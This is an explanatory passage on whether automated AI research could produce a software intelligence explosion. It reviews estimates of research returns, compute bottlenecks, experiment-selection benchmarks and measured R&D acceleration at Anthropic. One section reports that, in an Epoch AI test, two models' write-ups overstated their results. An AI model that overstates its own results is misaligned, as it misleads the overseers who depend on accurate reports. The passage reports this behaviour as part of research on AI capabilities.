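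If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, I rises in proportion to Q, and the growth rate of Q is proportional to Q^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. Each doubling of Q takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
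|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 1.35× | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8× | 0.89× | 6 months |
| 3 | 1.26× | 0.63× | 2.7 months |

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If r is 0.7, the first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to how fast leading systems improve today, when hardware is growing too. An r above 1 can't last forever, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows.

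### Published estimates

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

For example, if efficiency doubles every 8 months and research effort doubles every 12, r is 1.5.

Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because its developers update it often and anyone can test how much less computation each version needs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in image recognition and language modelling. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a separate estimate in 2025, also from image recognition. The table follows Tadepalli's comparison of these studies.

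| Source | r | Range | Data on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | No single figure | 1 to 4 | Several fields, with adjustments |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Image recognition |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Image recognition |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

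Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. Eth and Davidson's range also depends heavily on judgement. They started from estimates such as 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. They then allowed for improvements after pretraining and for entirely new abilities, each of which they thought might double r. Because all the data came from years when hardware was growing, they lowered the range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware.

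The estimate of r depends as much on the choice of input as on the choice of field. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff, which grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 per year, and its spending on compute, which grew at 1.3. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, total research effort grew at about 1.15. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 by this rate gives an r of about 0.96, roughly half their estimate from papers.

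That measure leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill think research effort grew more slowly outside the leading companies, so including everyone would probably raise r. Counts of language papers similarly leave out work from other fields, such as the image recognition research that inspired a technique transformers rely on.

For many technologies, Erdil and colleagues could not find any measure of research effort that predicted progress significantly better than assuming effort had no effect. Effort and efficiency often both rise smoothly, which makes their relationship hard to detect, so this result does not show that research is useless. But it is a good reason to distrust differences of a few tenths between estimates of r.

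### Tadepalli's two conditions

The basic model treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, instead divides AI research into many tasks. It tracks two kinds of progress separately:

- Efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

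An explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the work that only people can do limits overall progress. If only capability improves, companies spread the same amount of AI labour across more tasks.

**The efficiency condition.** Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year, or about 2.5-fold, and that staff at leading AI companies grow at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The returns are therefore

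0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only just more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates from the trend studies and retraining experiments described earlier. The last column shows what the returns would be if Tadepalli had used only one of the rates.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Weight | Returns if used alone |
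|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives running costs half the weight because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. This weighting is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on it. Equal weights would give an average of 0.79 and returns of 0.92, so progress would slow over time. The running-cost data also cover less than two years, while the image recognition data cover about a decade.

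**The capability condition.** No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The calculation is

k × s × h / [(1 − σ) × 0.86] = 3.45.

- h = 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of time horizons, which corresponds to a doubling every 131 days.
- s = 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from software rather than more training compute.
- k = 1.31 describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. At this value, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that remained for people.
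- σ = 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for too little on another. Higher values mean that the remaining human tasks hold research back less.

The result is well above 1, but k and σ are both uncertain. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, which would cut the returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, has nearly the same effect. With both changes, the returns would be about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so the time horizons may overstate how much real research AI can do.

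### Why 49 percent is not a probability

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

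Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

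Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the chance of an explosion. It is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose, and other reasonable choices would change it. For example, weighting the four efficiency measures equally would lower the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56 percent to about 42 percent. The simulation also assumes that the model is correct and that returns to research will follow their past pattern.

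The model includes only the compute used to run AI systems that are already trained, so the 49 percent does not account for a shortage of compute for experiments or for training new models. Ho and Whitfill would divide their own estimates of r by about three if experiment compute were held fixed. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, and it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

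The basic equation also leaves out the time research takes. Ho and Whitfill point out that it allows almost instant progress with enough researchers, although some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

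Training each new generation of AI also takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, developers could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

### A different test

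*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses more direct evidence of how much AI helps researchers. It measures capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index and estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

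Research productivity would double after five points if each point raised it by 15 percent, but doubling takes eight points at 9 percent. By this test the feedback loop is not yet strong enough, but the paper finds that the gain per point has been rising. The 9 percent figure is a rough estimate because it is based on engineers' reported productivity. Engineers may also get more help with writing code than with deciding what to test.

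Even if the loop became strong enough, AI could improve mainly at narrow research tasks, such as making training cheaper. It might improve much more slowly at other valuable work.

### Compute efficiency and sample efficiency in the models

Nearly all these estimates of r measure compute efficiency, either in training or in running a model. Efficiency in running a model fits the feedback loop best, because halving the compute an AI researcher uses lets the same chips run twice as many. Training efficiency fits less well because, as Ho and Whitfill note, using it in the equation requires assuming that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

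Sample efficiency has no such direct effect on the workforce, because a model that learned a skill from half as many examples might take just as much compute to run.

Eth and Davidson cite one estimate of r for sample efficiency, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, which means that doubling cumulative research effort cut the number of samples needed to about a third. The threshold of 1 for an explosion applies only if higher efficiency enlarges the research workforce in proportion, so this estimate does not mean that an explosion is likely.

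Sample efficiency could still affect whether the loop continues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes data as a separate input to capability. If AI systems ran short of good data on how to do research, better algorithms would add less to their abilities, and progress could fade even with r above 1. A method that learned from fewer examples would ease the shortage. The estimates of r don't show how likely progress is to fade this way, because they don't measure how much experience an AI system needs to become a good researcher.

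### Faster progress, but from growing compute

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, makes two corrections to earlier estimates of r, which push in opposite directions.

The first raises r. Earlier estimates for language models assumed that software progress cut the compute requirement about threefold per year, but Ho's best guess is now tenfold. Ho says this should raise r several-fold. The formula for steady growth gives a smaller increase, a factor of about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3), because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain. The tenfold rate also may not apply to the whole period, since progress may have been slower before developers began to invest heavily in post-training.

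The second correction lowers r, because standard estimates count gains that came only from larger training runs as research progress. In the earlier example, efficiency relative to an LSTM doubled every 19 months even though nobody invented anything after 2018. If the number of researchers had doubled every 12 months, the usual calculation would put r at 12/19, or about 0.63, when the true returns were zero.

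Such gains would stop if hardware were fixed. If research effort grows at Tadepalli's rate of 0.86, r stays above 1 only if enough of the yearly gain, measured in logarithms, would continue without growing compute.

| Measured gain per year | r if all of it came from research | Share that must remain for r to exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 78% |
| 10× | 2.7 | 37% |

Tadepalli reports that only 2.6-fold of the retraining study's 6,930-fold gain did not depend on scale. That is about 11 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms, or 12 percent with the 3,360-fold total in the study's latest version, which came out after Tadepalli wrote. Both shares are far below either threshold. However, the study's experiments used very small models and did not test better data. Counting only the scale-independent share is also too strict, because part of a scale-dependent gain arrives as soon as someone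 invents the method.

One reply to the objection is that automated researchers might find a new design that works much better at the scale companies can already afford, which would deliver the whole benefit without any more chips. They might also find many smaller improvements that work at every scale. Ho suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found more of them already, but accepts that a huge number of very capable automated researchers might succeed where people have not.

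Better data offers another way around the limit. Ho suggests that AI systems might improve one another by building better practice environments, which may not require larger training runs. Ho and Whitfill were more cautious in 2025, when they thought an explosion might be less likely if most progress came from data, although AI systems could check, filter and generate data themselves.

The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment gives a rough idea of what better data and methods can achieve with fixed compute. Together they raised efficiency 1.57-fold per year in training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, a continuous growth rate of 0.45. Dividing this by 0.86 gives an r of about 0.5. But the experiment left out expert-written and synthetic text, and research effort may have grown at a different rate between 2019 and 2025, so the true r could be much higher.

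Eth and Davidson add that hardware probably won't stay fixed when AI research becomes automated, which makes some kind of intelligence explosion more likely than these calculations suggest. Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, mainly because of limits on compute, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

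## How many experiments automated AI research can run

Improving an AI system takes both ideas and experiments to test them, though most growth models of AI research treat research effort as a single quantity. Automation would make ideas and code easy to produce, but experiments would still need chips and time. Experiment throughput, the number of informative experiments that researchers can finish in a given time, could therefore become the main limit on progress.

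### What an experiment costs in compute and time

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. That is enough for a million experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP, 10,000 of 10²² or 100 of 10²⁴. If 1,000 automated researchers each needed one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, completing all the runs would take ten months.

AI assistance probably helps most with small experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said that small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. They were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, because some algorithms work only at large scale.

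A company that tried new designs only in runs that were too small would reject some of the best ones, possibly including the transformer. According to the scaling laws from the retraining study, the transformer does worse than an LSTM in training runs below about 10¹³ FLOP, though that figure is rough because it lies below the range the researchers tested.

Large training runs also take time. If each model takes three months to train and helps design the next, only four generations fit in a year, however many researchers there are. Developers could fit in more by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

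Some research can't be divided among many workers. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, 1,000 researchers can finish it only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

times as fast as one. Phil Trammell's argument about dividing up work, mentioned in the previous section, concerns limits of this kind. An AI that thinks faster would shorten the sequence, except for the time it spends waiting for experiments to finish.

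### How easily labour replaces compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli's model applied to different research tasks, can also describe how easily research labour, L, replaces compute for experiments, K. Here L and K are multiples of today's levels. With equal weights, the standard formula for research output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L). The table holds compute fixed and increases labour.

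| σ | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 1,000× the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, compute caps output. As L grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The choice of σ matters little when labour increases tenfold but enormously when it increases a thousandfold, so evidence from the early stages of automation is a poor guide to the later ones.

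Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback loop leads to an explosion if σ is above 1 and returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this condition implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

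### Why the same data give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant.

H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies began to use far more compute per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute.

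They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the company's main training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

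The difference comes from how each version prices compute. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing labour if its price fell, but that labour can't replace compute if its price rose.

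The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. However, the estimate changed completely when they accounted for the size of frontier models, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

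### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Epoch AI has argued that AI research could resemble manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. According to the table, no amount of labour could make research more than about five times as fast at that elasticity. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from the rest of the economy imply maximum speed-ups from 2-fold to 100-fold, and that a maximum below 10-fold is implausible for AI research.

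Part of the reply is that factories are a poor comparison, because the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could increase research labour thousands of times over. Over longer periods, economists tend to find elasticities of substitution closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise within days or weeks.

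The economic data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one. The median answer was six times. The survey suggests that ability matters a lot, but the answers are guesses from a very small group.

Better researchers could also waste less compute, for example by testing ideas in smaller runs or stopping failures early. Suppose that one idea in ten works, and that every failure becomes obvious a tenth of the way through its run. Testing an idea then takes on average

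0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

of a full run, so the same chips can test about five times as many ideas. A sceptic can accept this and reply that it is a one-time gain. Once researchers have removed the waste, each new idea will still take more experiments to find than the last.

Davidson's most important argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles output, whatever the value of σ.

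Greater efficiency lets researchers run more experiments only if experiments don't have to grow along with the best models. If they do, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because efficiency makes experiments and the largest training run more powerful by the same factor. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. Algorithmic progress had also not slowed over the previous decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

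That history is evidence against a very strict limit. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have hidden a shortage of experiments. Some of the measured progress also came from larger training runs rather than new discoveries.

Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would matter little until late in an explosion. But even within this range, 1,000 times more labour could raise output by anywhere from 10-fold (at ρ = −0.2) to 32-fold (at ρ = 0). Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. Ho's later estimate of 15 percent for a similar gain is within that range.

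### Models that choose experiments better than experts

Researchers can test directly whether AI can get more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research tasks in areas such as fine-tuning and selecting training text. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming for all of them. This separates the choice of experiments from skill at writing code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or 120 hours in total.

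At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed,

where both figures are for reaching the same score. When two attempts ended with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn used the lower one. They counted the weaker attempt's full 40 hours, but only the hours the stronger attempt took to first reach that score.

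Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favored the experts, because it used the best human attempt on each task but the average of the model's six attempts.

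The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have not accelerated in this way, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. The number of experiments models need to reach a given result has fallen quickly, but the best result they can reach with all 40 hours has improved much more slowly.

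None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the tasks as to the models. In the attempts they reviewed, the best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

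*TasteVal* also offers some evidence that thinking can replace compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but total cost rose 53 percent. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no efficiency gain.

If a model could predict an experiment's result, it would not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. Large savings from skipping predictable experiments may be some years away, unless progress speeds up.

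The tasks are much easier to measure than most research at AI companies. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes, and every experiment fits on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The tests also ran one experiment at a time. More chips allow more experiments per round, but they don't give the model more rounds to learn from the results.

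Jaffe and Sherburn estimate how their trend would affect the feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That paper counted only the extra research AI could do with a given amount of inference compute. If AI also makes experiment compute about 15 percent more productive with each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the loop would sustain itself under most of the paper's assumptions. But this requires full automation. If people still received a third of research spending and experiments took more than about 30 percent, the loop would not sustain itself under any assumptions in the paper's range.

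### Tests of open-ended research

Choosing a worthwhile question is harder to test than choosing experiments for a given one. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Choosing problems therefore seems to be a clearer weakness than designing experiments, at least in AI safety research.

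In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

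Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar failure in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks with easily checked answers miss this kind of difficulty.

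In these tests, poor ideas or poor judgement seem to have held the agents back more than a shortage of chips. A larger budget might still have helped, since an agent with weak judgement can sometimes make up for it by trying more things. The evidence is very limited, covering only two papers and one training method, and newer models have replaced the two that Epoch AI tested.

### Measurements inside Anthropic

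The most direct evidence on automated research at a leading company comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so any tendency to overrate AI's role would inflate it. The 26 percent is also a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Epoch AI has tried to make such estimates more precise by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current models automate each one, though these ratings also depend on judgement.

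METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the pace of progress instead. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 18 months before that, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

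Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that figure.

A smaller study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence that the model caused the gain, but the task involved quick tests on an existing program, where experiments are least likely to be a constraint.

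### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that increase.

Capability depends on both software and training compute. If software normally supplies half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

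Better software depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, output rises with the square root of labour, so a 2-fold to 3-fold gain takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In May, METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because the sample was small, the questions were imprecise and people are bad at judging their own productivity gains. Code output suggests a lower minimum. Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors add each day implies coding agents make researchers more than twice as productive. Commenters on Kwa's post point out that work other than coding can limit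 the gain. If researchers spent half their time on essential work they could not speed up, faster coding could at most double their output.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to increase it faster. When researchers produce more ideas, each extra chip for testing them becomes more valuable. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

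software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company triples its experiment compute in response. Software progress is then 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, the same speed-up would take a ninefold gain in labour. Labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up in logarithmic terms, so if METR's 80 percent includes the effect of the extra compute, AI's own share falls to 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent.

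Tadepalli makes an argument about what Anthropic had reason to do, without measuring what it did. Increasing experiment compute in proportion makes sense if each extra chip costs the same and extra progress stays equally valuable. A company that has to take chips away from training or paying customers might increase experiment compute by less.

### Does the speed-up show that experiments are not yet limiting?

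*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But compute for training the main models is separate from compute for experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

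The speed-up is evidence against a very strict limit. If experiment compute had kept growing at its old rate and software improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast, σ would have to be above about 0.6 with equal weights, because a lower value would cap the gain below that level. The lower estimate of 1.4-fold overall progress implies that software improved only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even when σ is 0.5.

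It provides much less evidence about whether σ is above or below 1. With 10 times the labour and no additional experiment compute, the formula gives a 2.4-fold gain when σ is 0.7 and a 3.2-fold gain when σ is 1. Both are close to what METR's main estimate implies, given how uncertain the gain in labour is. With 1,000 times the labour, the gains would be 4.5-fold and 32-fold, respectively.

The need to run experiments has therefore not prevented a large speed-up at a company whose supply of compute is growing. It could still be slowing progress, since a constraint can reduce the benefit of extra labour long before it stops progress. If Anthropic did expand its experiment compute quickly, the speed-up may even be evidence that automated research depends heavily on that compute.

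Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over the past two years would help separate these possibilities. A better test would be to give similar teams the same AI researchers but different amounts of experiment compute, then compare how much each team improved a model. If teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, and their improvements still worked in full-size training runs, Davidson's view would be much more convincing.
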